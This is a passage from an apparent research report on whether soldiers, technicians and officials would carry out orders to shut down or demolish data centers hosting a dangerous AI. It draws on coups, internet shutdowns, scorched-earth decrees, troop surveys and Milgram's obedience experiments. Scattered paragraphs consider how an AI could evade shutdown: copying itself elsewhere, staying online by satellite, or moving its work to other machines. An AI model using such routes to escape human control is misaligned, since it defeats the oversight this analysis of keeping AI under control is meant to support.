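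So guilt depended more on what each officer knew than on who entered the server room. That fits the usual rule that soldiers must refuse only orders that are obviously illegal to them, but it also makes an officer who asks no questions safer in court, and a government that explains little may get more obedience from such people. It may get less from others, such as Colonel Kim, who grounded the helicopters because nobody would explain the flight.

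A government moving against an AI would have the same difficulty. It would want to keep the plan off any network the AI might be reading, so it might tell its officers as little as Kim Yong-hyun told his. Some officers would obey without asking why, and others would refuse to act until someone explained the order.

### The data center raids in Myanmar

When Myanmar's army seized power on February 1, 2021, one of its first acts was to send armed soldiers to break into data centers around the country at midnight and cut internet cables. Employees at three firms described the break-ins to reporters and showed them photographs of the severed cables, according to Reuters' *How Myanmar's military moved in on the telecoms sector* (2021). The Japan Times reported that soldiers with rifles and wire cutters ordered technicians at gunpoint to switch off the internet, then snipped wires without knowing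 what they were cutting.

Myanmar's network went down in stages. One monitoring project recorded a first drop in connectivity at about 3:30 a.m. and a larger one at about 6:50. At 5:30, another observer found that connectivity had fallen to 14 percent in the Magway region and 26 percent in Mandalay, but was still at 82 percent in Yangon, the largest city. Many regions had lost nothing yet. The Internet Society, a nonprofit that tracks shutdowns, concludes from differences between providers that the country had no single kill switch. Soldiers apparently had to shut down the network one company or building at a time, which took most of a night even though nobody was expecting them.

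The only reported resistance came from civilians. At one data center where employees resisted, soldiers held them at gunpoint and smashed monitors to frighten them, a source told Reuters. Some soldiers may have dawdled without anyone recording it, but the raids clearly did not stall. Many of the soldiers who deserted over the following year left because the army's killing of civilians disgusted them. An order to cut a cable in the middle of the night, with no crowd outside, was probably much easier to follow than the orders that came later.

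The first raids were crude, and most of the internet was back within hours. The army then shut it down every night, and in March it cut off mobile data altogether. It didn't need to break in again, because the companies now followed its orders. When executives at Telenor and Ooredoo, two foreign-owned operators, protested, the authorities told them to keep quiet or lose their licenses. One person in the industry said that if a firm disobeys, "they can just come in with guns and cut the wires," a threat the first raids had made believable.

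However, the army faced some limits on keeping people offline. In late April it began ordering companies to unblock certain apps and websites, starting with the apps of local banks.

Cutting network cables would be less effective against an AI, because a model in a disconnected data center can keep running while it has power. It would stop the model from copying itself elsewhere or attacking outside systems, which might help a great deal, but only if soldiers cut every cable and the site had no satellite link. To stop the model itself, they would also have to cut the main and backup power, which would require knowledge held by the technicians they had just threatened.

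### The Afghan shutdown and its reversal

On September 15, 2025, the fiber-optic network went down in Balkh, a province in northern Afghanistan. The governor's spokesman said that Hibatullah Akhundzada, the Taliban's supreme leader, had ordered the shutdown to "prevent vice". Over the next two days the cuts spread to Kandahar, Herat and at least seven other provinces. In some of them the authorities later reconnected a few users, such as government offices and banks, according to *Out of reach* (2025), a report by the United Nations mission in Afghanistan (UNAMA).

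Before the shutdown, officials tried to talk Akhundzada out of it. A delegation from the economy and finance ministries and the central bank traveled to Kandahar to tell him that all their operations relied on the internet. He replied that the Taliban's first leader had managed without it and told them to find other methods, according to sources quoted in Afghanistan International's *Taliban Orders Nationwide Shutdown Of Fibre-Optic Internet In Afghanistan* (2025). The chief justice, normally one of his most loyal supporters, reportedly failed to persuade him too. Akhundzada is said to have told him "I will accept no excuses," according to the same article.

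On September 29 the telecommunications regulator called in the companies that run the fiber network and told them to disconnect every province. When company officials asked on what authority, the regulator's representatives said that Akhundzada had given the order verbally and that the companies must carry it out. Some of the largest operators warned customers that they were suspending service on government orders (Afghanistan International's *Afghanistan Plunged Into Blackout After Nationwide Telecom, Internet Shutdown* (2025)). Minutes before the cut, an official told reporters that it would shut down 8,000 to 9,000 telecommunications towers and affect "everything across the country". The network went off at about 5 p.m., and connectivity fell below 1 percent of normal, according to AFP's *Taliban shut down communications across Afghanistan in bid to curb 'vice'*.

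The Taliban's shutdown of Afghanistan's internet was nearly complete, and the companies' own staff apparently carried it out without soldiers present. An accident could hardly have had the same effect, because the country does not depend on any single cable, as network analyst Doug Madory pointed out in *Taliban's internet shutdown in Afghanistan* (Hasrat-Nazimi and Sirat, 2025). But a few companies controlled nearly all of the network, and they obeyed. Some traders went to the border to buy Iranian SIM cards, and *Afghanistan gets the internet back 2 days after Taliban's unexplained web shutdown* (CBS News, 2025) drew on people inside the country who were still online through Starlink satellites. An AI with a satellite dish could have stayed online the same way.

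The government soon felt the effects itself. Police switched to high-frequency radios and motorcycle messengers, and officials could not process passports. Almost all banks closed. Flights stopped because air traffic control had gone offline, and hundreds of trucks waited at one crossing on the Iranian border. UNAMA interviewed 111 people afterwards, including a doctor who said that five malnourished children died on the first night because the hospital was short-staffed and could not call in other doctors. With no official explanation, rumors spread that American forces had landed or that there had been a coup. A journalist said that some members of the Taliban authorities tried to flee and that others felt betrayed.

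Sirajuddin Haqqani, the Taliban interior minister, went to Kandahar to ask for the internet to be restored but failed, according to Afghanistan International's *Taliban Interior Minister Fails To Reverse Internet Ban* (2025). What happened next is less certain, but a BBC investigation, summarized in Asia-Plus' *Split within the Taliban* (2026), found that Haqqani, the defense minister, the communications minister and a deputy prime minister went to the prime minister, Hasan Akhund, instead. They argued that a long blackout would cripple banking and essential state services. They then openly defied the Taliban leader's order to cut the internet and took responsibility for it. Service returned at about 5 p.m. on October 1, 48 hours after it stopped.

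The BBC's account relies on insiders, and the Taliban's spokesman called it unfounded, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Two UN documents support part of it. The Secretary-General's *The situation in Afghanistan and its implications for international peace and security* (2025) and the sanctions monitors' report in the Security Council's *Letter dated 8 December 2025* (2025) both mention reports that the prime minister ordered service restored. Neither treats this as established, and the monitors add that the underlying reasons for the shutdown are unclear. Akhundzada may have quietly given way, but if he had refused Haqqani only a day earlier, a decision made in Kabul seems more likely.

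The ministers may also have acted out of self-interest. The blackout threatened officials' privileges and sources of money, according to Geo News (2026). The ministers were also unusually hard to punish. Haqqani and the defense minister led some of the country's strongest armed factions, and because several ministers shared responsibility, Akhundzada could not punish one without confronting them all. This made refusing together safer than refusing alone, as in the two-unit game.

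Akhundzada chose not to escalate, and he may still have got part of what he wanted. AP's *Taliban internet and social media restrictions violate Afghan rights, U.N. experts say* (2025) cites United Nations experts as saying that the authorities restricted access to popular social media platforms from October 7.

### Comparing the three orders

| | South Korea, 2024 | Myanmar, 2021 | Afghanistan, 2025 |
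|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave the order | The president, through his defense minister | Army leaders, during their coup | The supreme leader, verbally |
| Stated reason | Suspected election fraud | None reported for the raids | Preventing "vice" |
| Who carried it out | Soldiers | Soldiers, and technicians at gunpoint | Telecom companies, on the regulator's instructions |
| Form of resistance | Legal objections and stalling | Staff at one data center resisted | Appeals to the leader, then a decision to restore service |
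| How fast it came | Within about two and a half hours | On the spot | Appeals before the cut, defiance after about two days |
| What happened to the service | No reported interruption; troops took nothing away | Mostly back within hours, then cut nightly | Off for 48 hours, then back with restrictions |

The dispute in South Korea most resembles an argument about a dangerous AI. An official test had shown what an attacker could do to the servers, and people disagreed about whether anyone had done it. Safety tests of AI models also show what a model could do. A model that breaks into a network during a test may never have tried it elsewhere, so a president who cited the test as proof of an attack would be repeating Yoon's mistake.

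The South Korean officers who resisted do not seem to have argued about election fraud. The lawyers asked which crime the search was supposed to investigate, and Colonel Kim asked what the flight was for. In their reported arguments, the Afghan ministers didn't dispute that the internet spread immorality, but said the state could not function without it. People can resist an order against a computer system without taking a view on the technical question, so a government that publishes excellent evidence against an AI will have answered only one of their possible objections. It would also need a legal basis it could show officers, and a plan for the hospitals and banks that use the same building.

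None of these orders was a response to an attack that was visibly hurting people, so they are poor evidence of whether soldiers and police would obey during the open attack that optimists have in mind. In Afghanistan the shutdown itself hurt people, and in South Korea most people saw nothing wrong until the president appeared on television.

The resistance that changed the outcome took much longer than breaking a machine does. South Korea's parliament voted two hours and 35 minutes after the declaration, which was very quick for a parliament but far too slow to stop a soldier from destroying a server. The Afghan ministers needed two days, even after the provincial cuts had given them two weeks of warning. They could succeed that late only because the companies had disconnected the network without damaging it. If Akhundzada had ordered the towers demolished and the companies had obeyed, the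 ministers could not have switched the network back on.

A government has reasons both to demolish infrastructure and to shut it down temporarily. Demolition leaves opponents less time to stop the order, and they can't reverse it afterwards. But people find an order easier to obey if they know they can reverse it, and a mistake does less harm. If the threat is in dispute, a leader might get more cooperation by asking engineers to turn off the power for 48 hours than by asking them to lay explosives, though the argument would start again after the 48 hours.

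Rank seems to have mattered as well. Civilians on a night shift could not stop soldiers with rifles, and South Korean colonels could delay an operation but not call it off. Only ministers with armed followers overturned a leader's decision, and they acted only after his order had begun to damage institutions they ran. Generals whose army depended on the AI would have the same motive and would be hard to force to back down.

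Civilian technicians did much of the work in Myanmar and apparently all of it in Afghanistan. Unlike soldiers, they can go home, but in these two countries they mostly complied. The Burmese technicians had guns pointed at them, and the Afghan companies had a regulator they would not have wanted to defy. Neither group had much time to organize. Some sabotage could have gone unreported, because a technician who deliberately mislabels a cable or doesn't mention a backup generator leaves little trace. In Afghanistan, though, it can't have had much effect if connectivity fell below 1 percent.

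Governments in democracies could not count on the same obedience. An American or German company would call its lawyers, its engineers could talk to the press, and a judge might step in before anyone carried out the order. Soldiers who tried to act without the company's staff would have to guess which wires to cut, as the soldiers in Yangon did.

### Wartime strikes on foreign data centers

Armed forces attacking another country's data center avoid most of these problems. In March 2026, during the war that the United States and Israel fought with Iran, Amazon's cloud computing division reported that drones had directly hit two of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates. A nearby strike also damaged a third in Bahrain. The company described structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting. News organizations attributed the drones to Iran.

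The drone crews' feelings about their orders are not public, but they had few of the South Koreans' reasons to hesitate. Their country was at war, the buildings belonged to a company from an enemy state, and no one from their home towns worked there. They would also lose nothing when the machines failed, because an attack abroad harms other people's customers. The Afghan ministers, by contrast, rebelled because their own banks and ministries were offline. The crews also needed no technicians, because they could start a fire with a drone without having to identify particular cables.

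But an attacker who never enters the building cannot check whether a particular program has stopped running. Cloud companies also keep spare capacity elsewhere so that customers can move their work when a site fails, and Amazon advised its customers to do so. A capable AI could presumably move its own work too if it had access to other machines.

The strikes leave little doubt that armed forces can damage a commercial data center, but they are much weaker evidence that a crew would obey an order to bomb one in its own country. A pilot ordered to bomb a building outside the capital would know that fellow citizens, perhaps including relatives, lived nearby and relied on the local power supply and hospital. The pilot would probably ask why the government had not sent someone to turn the data center off. A commander could have a good answer, such as that the AI's allies were guarding the gate,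 but the pilot would have to believe it. Air crews seldom need that much persuading to attack an enemy's buildings in wartime.

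## Wartime orders to demolish a country's own infrastructure

Retreating governments have often ordered soldiers to destroy their own country's infrastructure so that the enemy could not use it. These scorched-earth orders resemble an order to destroy digital infrastructure at home more than orders to strike abroad do, because the soldiers' own country suffers the damage. In 1945 Germans left standing most of the factories that had survived Allied bombing, although Hitler had ordered their destruction. But Chinese soldiers in 1938 and Soviet engineers in 1941 carried out such orders, and the resulting floods killed a great many of their own people.

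### Hitler's decree of March 19, 1945

American troops captured a bridge over the Rhine on March 7, 1945, and Germany's last offensive, in Hungary, collapsed on March 16, according to The National WWII Museum's *Sealing the Third Reich's Downfall*. On March 19, Hitler signed an order later nicknamed the Nero Decree, after the Roman emperor who supposedly burned Rome. The text, published in the German Historical Institute's *Hitler’s “Scorched Earth” Decree (Nero Decree)*, orders the destruction of all military, transport, communications, industrial and supply installations in Germany that the enemy might use, "either now or later".

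In 1944 Hitler's armaments minister, Albert Speer, had persuaded officials in threatened areas to disable factories instead of destroying them, usually by removing a few essential parts. Speer argued that Germany would soon recapture the factories and want to restart them. Hitler began his order by rejecting this compromise, writing that it was a mistake to expect any further use from installations left whole or "only temporarily paralyzed".

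Hitler divided the demolition work between the army and the Nazi Party. Military commanders were to destroy military sites, transport and communications. The Gauleiters, who ran the party's regions, were to destroy factories, utilities and anything else of value, and the troops had to help them. Further orders, as Speer later summarized them, specified gasworks, waterworks and food stores, along with every bridge, ship, freight car and locomotive.

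Hitler gave a military reason in the decree. But in a letter to him ten days later, Speer recalled Hitler saying, on the evening before he signed it, that if Germany lost the war its people would perish too, so there was no need to preserve even the basis for a primitive existence.

### How ministers and managers diluted the decree

Speer described the resistance in detail in June 1946, while on trial for his life at Nuremberg. In the trial transcript on Project Gutenberg, he says he had halted production of industrial explosives in February so that the mines would run short. After the decree, he toured the most threatened regions. He told people in the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial area, to drop explosives down the mines, and he gave the most important plants submachine guns to fight off demolition parties. He also lobbied army commanders to spare bridges. Meanwhile, an official in the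 party's head office held back orders to evacuate civilians.

Speer told the court that such measures were less dangerous than they might seem because, by early 1945, any reasonable person was glad to go along if somebody else took responsibility. A minister's instructions let a nervous manager act without taking that responsibility himself, and gave him some reason to think that other managers would do the same.

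Hitler summoned Speer on March 29. In Speer's version, Hitler demanded that Speer deny the war was lost, and Speer answered, "The war is lost." Hitler gave him 24 hours to reconsider. Speer then promised to be loyal, and in return Hitler put him back in charge of the demolitions. The historian Adam Tooze notes in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006) that no authentic record of the meeting exists, only Speer's unreliable memoirs and the mocking diary of Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister. Goebbels wrote that Speer had "given in". Tooze concludes that Speer opposed the decree but did not say so to Hitler's face.

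Hitler then signed two implementing orders that changed what people had to do.

| Order | Factories and utilities | Bridges, transport and communications |
|---|---|---|
| March 19 | Destroy | Destroy |
| March 30 | Disable, except for especially important plants that Hitler would have destroyed | Destroy |
| April 7 | No change | Destroy bridges that matter to military operations; for much of the rest, disabling is enough |

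Speer drafted the March 30 order himself, and Hitler had him supervise the demolitions even though he was the person most likely to shirk the task. The order required Speer to submit his instructions for Hitler's approval, but he issued them the same day without doing so. These instructions let local authorities disable factories and make bridges unusable without blowing them up.

A German archive holds papers on the two orders with handwritten corrections by both Hitler and Speer, according to the German Historical Institute. Hitler therefore knew he was accepting the compromise he had rejected on March 19. The Nero Decree is a weaker example of disobedience than it first appears, because a manager who removed a few parts from his generators in April and hid them was arguably following orders.

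Speer also made the demolition orders harder to follow. On April 5 he issued six orders in a general's name to protect railway lines, although he had no authority to do so. He told the court that amid so many conflicting orders, his would at least cause confusion. An officer with two contradictory orders can follow the one he prefers and use the contradiction as an excuse.

### The bridges

German soldiers went on blowing up bridges. They destroyed almost every bridge over the Rhine, according to the Deutschlandmuseum's *Hitler’s “Nero Order” Badge*. Many were destroyed before March 19 under earlier orders, so they are better evidence of how soldiers treated demolition orders in general than of how they responded to the decree. But the destruction continued after that date, and Speer admitted in 1946 that its results were visible all over Germany, Austria and Poland.

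The worst demolition that Tooze describes took place at Strehla, on the Elbe, on April 22, two weeks before the war ended. Soldiers desperate to escape the Red Army blew up a pontoon bridge while hundreds of civilians were still crossing it. As many as 400 people may have died.

The soldiers and the factory managers served the same regime in the same weeks, and both could see that the war was lost. The certainty of defeat therefore cannot explain why the soldiers demolished the bridges while the factories survived.

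Part of the explanation is that blowing up a bridge took few people. Army engineers usually placed the charges in advance, and one officer could order them fired. To destroy a factory, a Gauleiter needed explosives and experts from the army, and he had to overcome opposition from managers and workers who hoped to earn a living there after the war. Soldiers also had their own reason to blow up a bridge, since doing so might protect them from enemy tanks for another day.

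Fear also pushed officers to carry out demolition orders. Speer testified that Hitler had eight officers shot over a bridge and announced it in the armed forces bulletin on March 18 as a warning. Historians usually count four, executed after the Americans took the bridge at Remagen. Engineers had tried to destroy it, but the main charge failed to go off. Other officers could conclude that they might be executed even for an honest failure, which made stalling risky.

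Two industrialists in the Ruhr, Albert Vögler and Walter Rohland, bargained with local commanders over one of the most important bridges in the area. The two sides agreed to make the bridge impassable but leave its power, water and gas lines intact. The Americans arrived before the argument was over.

### How much credit Speer deserves

Speer's story helped him. The court sentenced him to 20 years in prison, while several other ministers hanged, and for decades many people thought of him as the decent Nazi who had saved German industry. Tooze checks that reputation against the archives. In a memorandum of March 15, Speer did ask Hitler to have factories in the west disabled rather than destroyed. But in a second memorandum three days later, which historians found only much later, he also tried to prolong the war. He proposed massing every available soldier on the river lines for a last stand,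 in the hope that a few more weeks of fighting might "demand respect from the enemy".

Much of the rest of his testimony is hard to check. In Echternkamp, Kunz and colleagues (2008), *Der Zusammenbruch des Deutschen Reiches 1945*, part of Germany's official military history of the war, Andreas Kunz warns that the written and oral sources get much worse toward the end of the war. He thinks historians of the final months have to settle for what is typical and plausible. Local officials and managers also had reason to exaggerate, because after May 1945 a man who could say he had defied Hitler to save the waterworks was in a much better position with the occupying powers.

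The texts of the orders survive, however, and most of the factories were left standing, so the decree clearly failed where industry was concerned. Speer's cover probably helped, but managers also had strong reasons of their own to stall, and they seldom had to do so for long. They could wait until American troops arrived, as the South Korean investigators waited near the election commission, and the order could then no longer be enforced. The Deutschlandmuseum says that only a lack of time prevented more destruction, which suggests that a slower Allied advance would have put the managers under much more pressure.

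The National WWII Museum quotes Hitler biographer Ian Kershaw, who calls the decree's failure "the first obvious sign that Hitler's authority was beginning to wane". The failure did not lead to open revolt. Even when defeat was certain, Germans with doubts either kept quiet or spoke up and lost their posts, according to Times Higher Education's review of *The End*, Kershaw's book on the regime's last months. Many of the people who spared factories in April continued to support the war effort in other ways until May.

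### Choltitz and Paris

General Dietrich von Choltitz, the last German commander of Paris, claimed to have disobeyed a similar order. In August 1944 he received instructions to destroy the city's waterworks, power plants and dozens of bridges. On August 23 Hitler added that the Allies must find "nothing but a field of ruins", according to Smithsonian magazine's *During World War II, the Liberation of Paris Saved the French Capital*. Choltitz stalled and surrendered two days later with the city largely intact. In his 1951 memoir he wrote that he disobeyed because he knew Hitler was crazy.

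Historians have good reasons to doubt that General Choltitz saved Paris. Lionel Dardenne, who works at a French museum of the Resistance, argues in The Local's *Nazi general didn't save Paris* (2014) that Choltitz lacked the troops, explosives and air support to level the city. Choltitz had also taken part in the destruction of Rotterdam and Sevastopol, apparently without regret. Michael Neiberg reaches the same conclusion in his book *The Blood of Free Men*, reviewed in Maclean's. He argues that the uprising in the city left Choltitz powerless and that the general surrendered to save his men from the crowds.

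A lack of means explains the survival of Paris as a whole better than the survival of its bridges, which a few dozen engineers could have damaged badly in a night. Dardenne allows that Choltitz may have spared a few of them. So the case offers at most a little evidence of refusal, since Choltitz lacked the means for much of the destruction.

### The Yellow River and the Dnieper dam

In June 1938 the Japanese army was advancing through central China toward Zhengzhou, a railway junction from which it could attack Wuhan, the temporary capital. China's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, approved a plan to stop the army by breaking the dikes that held the Yellow River above the surrounding plain. The first attempts failed, so soldiers moved to Huayuankou, near Zhengzhou, where they dug through the dike in shifts for several days. The river broke through on June 9.

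The flood covered thousands of square kilometers of farmland and drove millions of people from their homes. The government had kept the plan secret, so most villagers downstream had no useful warning. After the war, Chinese officials estimated that more than 800,000 people had died, many from hunger and disease in the years after the flood. Some later estimates are nearer half a million. The government blamed Japanese bombs for the flood. The flood halted the Japanese advance on Zhengzhou, but the Japanese took another route and captured Wuhan that October.

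The dam at Zaporizhzhia, in Soviet Ukraine, was one of the largest power stations in Europe, and the Soviet government had made it a symbol of its industrial progress. When German troops reached the Dnieper in August 1941, the government ordered the dam's destruction to deny them its electricity and the crossing along its top. On August 18 a small team of military engineers set off about 20 tons of explosives inside it and tore a gap more than 100 meters wide. The flood hit civilians downstream, as well as Soviet soldiers whom nobody had warned. Nobody made a reliable count of the dead, and estimates range from a few thousand to 100,000.

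The standard accounts do not describe any serious refusal in either case. This is weak evidence about what the soldiers felt, because both governments censored their newspapers and a private who dug slowly would have left no record. But the soldiers did carry out the orders, which is especially striking in the Chinese case because they had days to think about the villages below them.

### What separates the cases

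| Case | Did defeat look certain? | Purpose a soldier might accept | Who had to cooperate | Reversible option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German factories, 1945 | Yes | Hardly any | Party officials, troops, managers and workers all over the country | Yes, officially from March 30 | Mostly left standing |
| German bridges, 1945 | Yes | Delaying the enemy | A few engineers at each bridge | Rarely | Mostly destroyed |
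| Paris, 1944 | To Choltitz, yes | Little, apart from the bridges | Many more troops than he had | None offered | Mostly left standing |
| Yellow River, 1938 | No | Stopping an invasion | Hundreds of soldiers at one place | None | Carried out |
| Dnieper dam, 1941 | No | Denying the enemy power and a crossing | A small team | None that would block the crossing | Carried out |

The results best fit the explanation that soldiers comply when they can accept the purpose of the demolition, since they carried it out in every case that had such a purpose. But five cases are too few to separate causes that tend to occur together. Like the uprisings, they are also not a representative sample, because armies have blown up thousands of bridges that hardly anybody writes about. Soldiers probably carry out most wartime demolition orders.

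The Chinese and Soviet soldiers knew that they were being invaded. Engineers sent to a data center might see no sign of the AI except rows of machines, so they would have to take the purpose of the demolition on trust. If an AI were crashing power grids from that building, the order would resemble one to blow up a bridge as enemy tanks approached. If the evidence were a classified report that half the country disbelieved, the order would be more like one to wreck a waterworks, because the engineers would know what the hospital would lose but could only guess at the benefit.

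Against an AI, certain defeat would be a reason to disobey mainly if soldiers thought the AI had already copied itself beyond reach. Destroying one more building would then seem as pointless as blowing up a gasworks in April 1945. Soldiers would therefore be more likely to obey an early order, although there would also be less evidence against the AI at that stage.

The number of people involved in a demolition seems to matter less than how many of them can stop it. Hundreds of soldiers dug at Huayuankou, but they worked on one dike under one command, whereas any of several people could delay the demolition of a German factory. A single data center with a military team inside it would be more like the dam. A campaign against twenty sites would have the weaknesses of Hitler's decree if the army had to wait for the police, the police for the power company, and the company for its lawyers. A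 government could avoid some of these weaknesses by giving one commander the whole task at each site.

Preparation also helped at the bridges, where charges were often in place before the order came. Few companies would allow explosives in their server halls, but a government could agree with the operator in advance on which breakers to open and who would open them, so that fewer people would have to decide on the day.

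Almost any data center can be disabled reversibly, and with one advantage over the method German managers had: technicians can cut power to the racks that run the AI and leave the hospital's racks on. This removes one of the strongest objections to the order. The German experience suggests that people who would never blow up a plant will readily remove some of its parts.

They were willing partly because they expected somebody to put the parts back soon. Such easy repair did no harm in 1945, because the regime that wanted the factories destroyed was about to fall, and it helped in Afghanistan, where ministers could restore the internet after two days. It would be a weakness in a shutdown meant to stop an AI. A technician who sympathized with the company or thought the shutdown was a mistake could report the racks as disabled but leave them an hour's work from running again. A government that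 chose to disable a data center would therefore need to remove the parts and post guards it trusted at the building.

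## What soldiers say they would do and what obedience experiments show

Historical cases show how people responded to orders to wreck infrastructure, but seldom what they had expected to do. Surveys record what soldiers say they would do, and laboratory experiments measure how people respond to unpleasant orders. Neither seems to have tested an order to attack a data center, so their evidence concerns other orders, mostly to hurt people.

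### The UMass Amherst survey of American troops

From June 13 to June 30, 2025, the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty American troops about unlawful orders. Eighty percent understood their duty to uphold the Constitution, human rights and humanitarian law even when ordered otherwise (UMass Amherst, 2025).

Charli Carpenter, who directs the lab, and the doctoral student Geraldine Santoso described the answers in an article that Asia Times republished. Nine percent of the troops said they would "obey any order", another 9 percent did not know, and 2 percent had no comment. The 80 percent appears to be the remainder. It seems to consist of people who could describe an order they ought to disobey, which is much easier than disobeying one.

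The troops wrote their descriptions in their own words. About a quarter mentioned orders that were obviously wrong, criminal or unconstitutional, and 8 percent mentioned immoral ones. Just over 40 percent gave specific examples. The most common was harming civilians, at 26 percent, and another 15 percent gave others, such as torturing prisoners or harming American troops. None of the answers Carpenter and Santoso report concerns the destruction of property or infrastructure. People asked for an example of a crime tend to name the worst one they can think of, so the omission doesn't prove that troops would accept such an order.

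The lab also asked which acts would be so obviously unlawful that troops would have to disobey. OpenVoiceNews' *U.S. Troops Navigate Duty Amid Illegal Orders* (2025) reports that 45 percent chose shooting unarmed civilians, 43 percent starving a civilian population, 37 percent torturing prisoners and 35 percent firebombing a city. Of the acts it lists, only firebombing destroys buildings, and it also kills the people inside. Since fewer than half of the troops called shooting unarmed civilians obviously unlawful, very few would probably say the same of demolishing an empty data center.

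These figures may not represent the armed forces as a whole. A random sample of 818 would have a margin of error of about 3.4 points, but Carpenter and Santoso do not explain how the lab recruited the troops. Troops who agree to answer questions about illegal orders may have thought about such orders more than most.

The order of the questions changed the answers. Of the troops who were first asked whether they would drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city if ordered to, 69 percent said yes. Of those who first had to comment on the duty to disobey unlawful orders, 56 percent said yes. In another question, a reminder that shooting civilians violates international law raised the share who said they would refuse to do it by 8 percentage points.

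So a few sentences about the law can change the answers of roughly one soldier in ten. If a similar reminder reduced each unit's chance of complying by 13 points, from 95 percent to 82, the chance of shutting down all twenty sites in the earlier example would fall from 36 percent to 2. With one reserve unit per site, that chance would fall from 95 percent to 52. The real effect would probably be smaller, because a reminder about unlawful orders is less relevant to an empty building than to a city full of people.

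### Opinions that change with events

The lab ran a second survey with the polling company YouGov from June 9 to June 23, 2025, while Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities. UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority* reports that 32 percent of the 750 veterans and active-duty personnel surveyed supported letting the president alone decide on a nuclear launch, and that support fell by 10 points during those two weeks.

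The evidence for the fall is suggestive but thin. The lab divided the answers into three phases, and if each phase had about 250 people, a difference of eight points could easily arise by chance. People who answer a survey promptly may also differ from those who answer late. Most of the respondents were probably no longer serving. Human Security Lab's *Military v. Civilian Attitudes Toward Nuclear Use and Legality* describes a similar sample from 2024 in which 47 percent were 65 or older.

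This survey also included a question about a nuclear attack on a city. Of those who responded, 44 percent said they would take part, far fewer than in the survey of serving troops, and 42 percent said they would refuse. The remaining 14 percent chose "other", and many of them wrote that they would ask for more information, protest up the chain of command, resign or go absent without leave. Age and experience may explain some of the difference between the surveys, but the wording probably matters too, because many people given a third option would rather stall than obey or refuse.

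In September 2026 the pollster Change Research surveyed 156 serving American troops for Common Defense, a progressive veterans' group. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Plurality of active-duty service members oppose Iran war* (2026), 48 percent opposed using the military in the war with Iran, and opponents outnumbered supporters by 16 points. With so few respondents, the margin of error would be about 8 points even if the sample was random. The war was still going on, so troops can clearly oppose a mission without refusing to take part in it.

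Soldiers who object strongly can apply for discharge or noncombatant work as conscientious objectors. *As Morale Sags, More Military Service Members Are Having a Crisis* (Mann-Shafir, 2026) reports that organizations advising troops on their rights were getting more inquiries about this than ever before. Making an inquiry takes more effort than answering a survey question, but it is legal and does not commit the soldier to anything. The application process is also far too slow to affect an order that a unit has to carry out the same day.

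Researchers seem to have asked police officers, and soldiers in other countries, much less about orders of this kind. This gap is serious because police might well arrive at a data center first.

### Milgram's experiments

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, began the best-known experiments on obedience in 1961. He recruited members of the public, mostly men, for what he said was a study of memory. Each volunteer played a "teacher" who had to give a "learner" in another room an electric shock for every wrong answer. The shocks started at 15 volts and rose in steps of 15 to 450. The learner worked for Milgram, and the shocks were fake. If a teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four scripted prods, starting with a request to continue and ending with the statement that the teacher had no other choice.

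*Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* (Haslam and Reicher, 2012) reports that in the baseline version of Milgram's experiment, every participant went to at least 300 volts and 65 percent went to 450. Milgram then changed one feature at a time, usually with 40 new participants. The results below come from his book *Obedience to Authority* (1974), and the right-hand column gives a rough counterpart in an operation against an AI.

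| Version | Went to 450 volts | Rough counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else worked the switch | 93% | Guarding the gate while technicians cut the power |
| Learner in another room (baseline) | 65% | Cutting the power to people out of sight |
| Learner in the same room | 40% | Acting while staff are still in the building |
| Teacher had to press the learner's hand onto a metal plate | 30% | Dragging the staff out |
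| Experimenter gave orders by telephone | 21% | Orders from a distant headquarters |
| Two fellow teachers refused | 10% | Two neighboring units refuse |
| Two experimenters gave opposite orders | 0% | The president and a senior general disagree |

Obedience fell by more than half when the experimenter left the room. Several participants then told him over the telephone that they were raising the voltage while they kept giving the weakest shock. Nobody had suggested this to them, so pretending to comply seems to come naturally to people who dislike an order and have no supervisor nearby.

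The two fellow teachers, who were also working for Milgram, showed participants that other people were willing to stop but gave them no new information about the shocks. Their effect supports the idea that obedience is a coordination problem. In the version where two experimenters disagreed, nearly everyone stopped at once, so a government divided in public might lose far more obedience than one that merely has a weak case. But that version had only 20 participants, and a soldier who hears two contradictory orders knows who has the higher rank.

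The percentages may overstate how often people obey when they think they are doing real harm. Götz, Mitschke and Eder (2023), in *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority*, cite a re-analysis of Milgram's records in which participants who doubted the shocks were real gave stronger ones, on average, than those who believed they were. They also note that other laboratories have reproduced Milgram's original finding.

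### Burger's replication and the dispute over why people obey

Ethics committees would no longer allow Milgram's full experiment, so Jerry Burger, a psychologist at Santa Clara University, repeated only part of it in *Replicating Milgram* (2009). He stopped everyone at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out. About four-fifths of Milgram's participants who got past that point had gone on to the end, so being willing to continue past it is a fair sign that someone would obey fully. Of Burger's 40 participants, 70 percent were ready to continue, compared with 82.5 percent at the same point in Milgram's experiment.

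Burger also had some participants watch another teacher refuse first, and 63 percent of them were still ready to go on. One early refusal made little difference, although two had greatly reduced obedience in Milgram's experiment. The two studies measured obedience at different points, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that an operation could continue after a single refusal.

Milgram thought that people who obey enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of the authority and no longer feel responsible. Haslam and Reicher argue instead that people obey because they identify with the cause. On this account, Milgram's participants continued because they believed in science and wanted to help the scientist, and they would have stopped if they had not cared about his purpose.

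Burger's results give this some support. His participants often continued when the experimenter told them the experiment required it, but none continued after the fourth prod, the one most like a plain order. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only people who had already resisted three prods heard the fourth.

Götz and colleagues describe mixed evidence from other studies on whether people obey because they identify with science. In one study, participants mostly obeyed more when the task resembled typical science. But a re-analysis of Milgram's archives found that few of the obedient participants said they had obeyed because they identified with science.

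The dispute affects how a government should talk to its troops. If Milgram was right, a firm order and a promise to take the blame would do the most to make them comply. If Haslam and Reicher are right, troops would need to believe that the operation protects people they care about, and insisting on rank might make reluctant troops resist more. The German managers who went along with Speer in 1945 fit both theories, because his instructions relieved them of responsibility and they also wanted the factories to survive.

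### Experiments with soldiers

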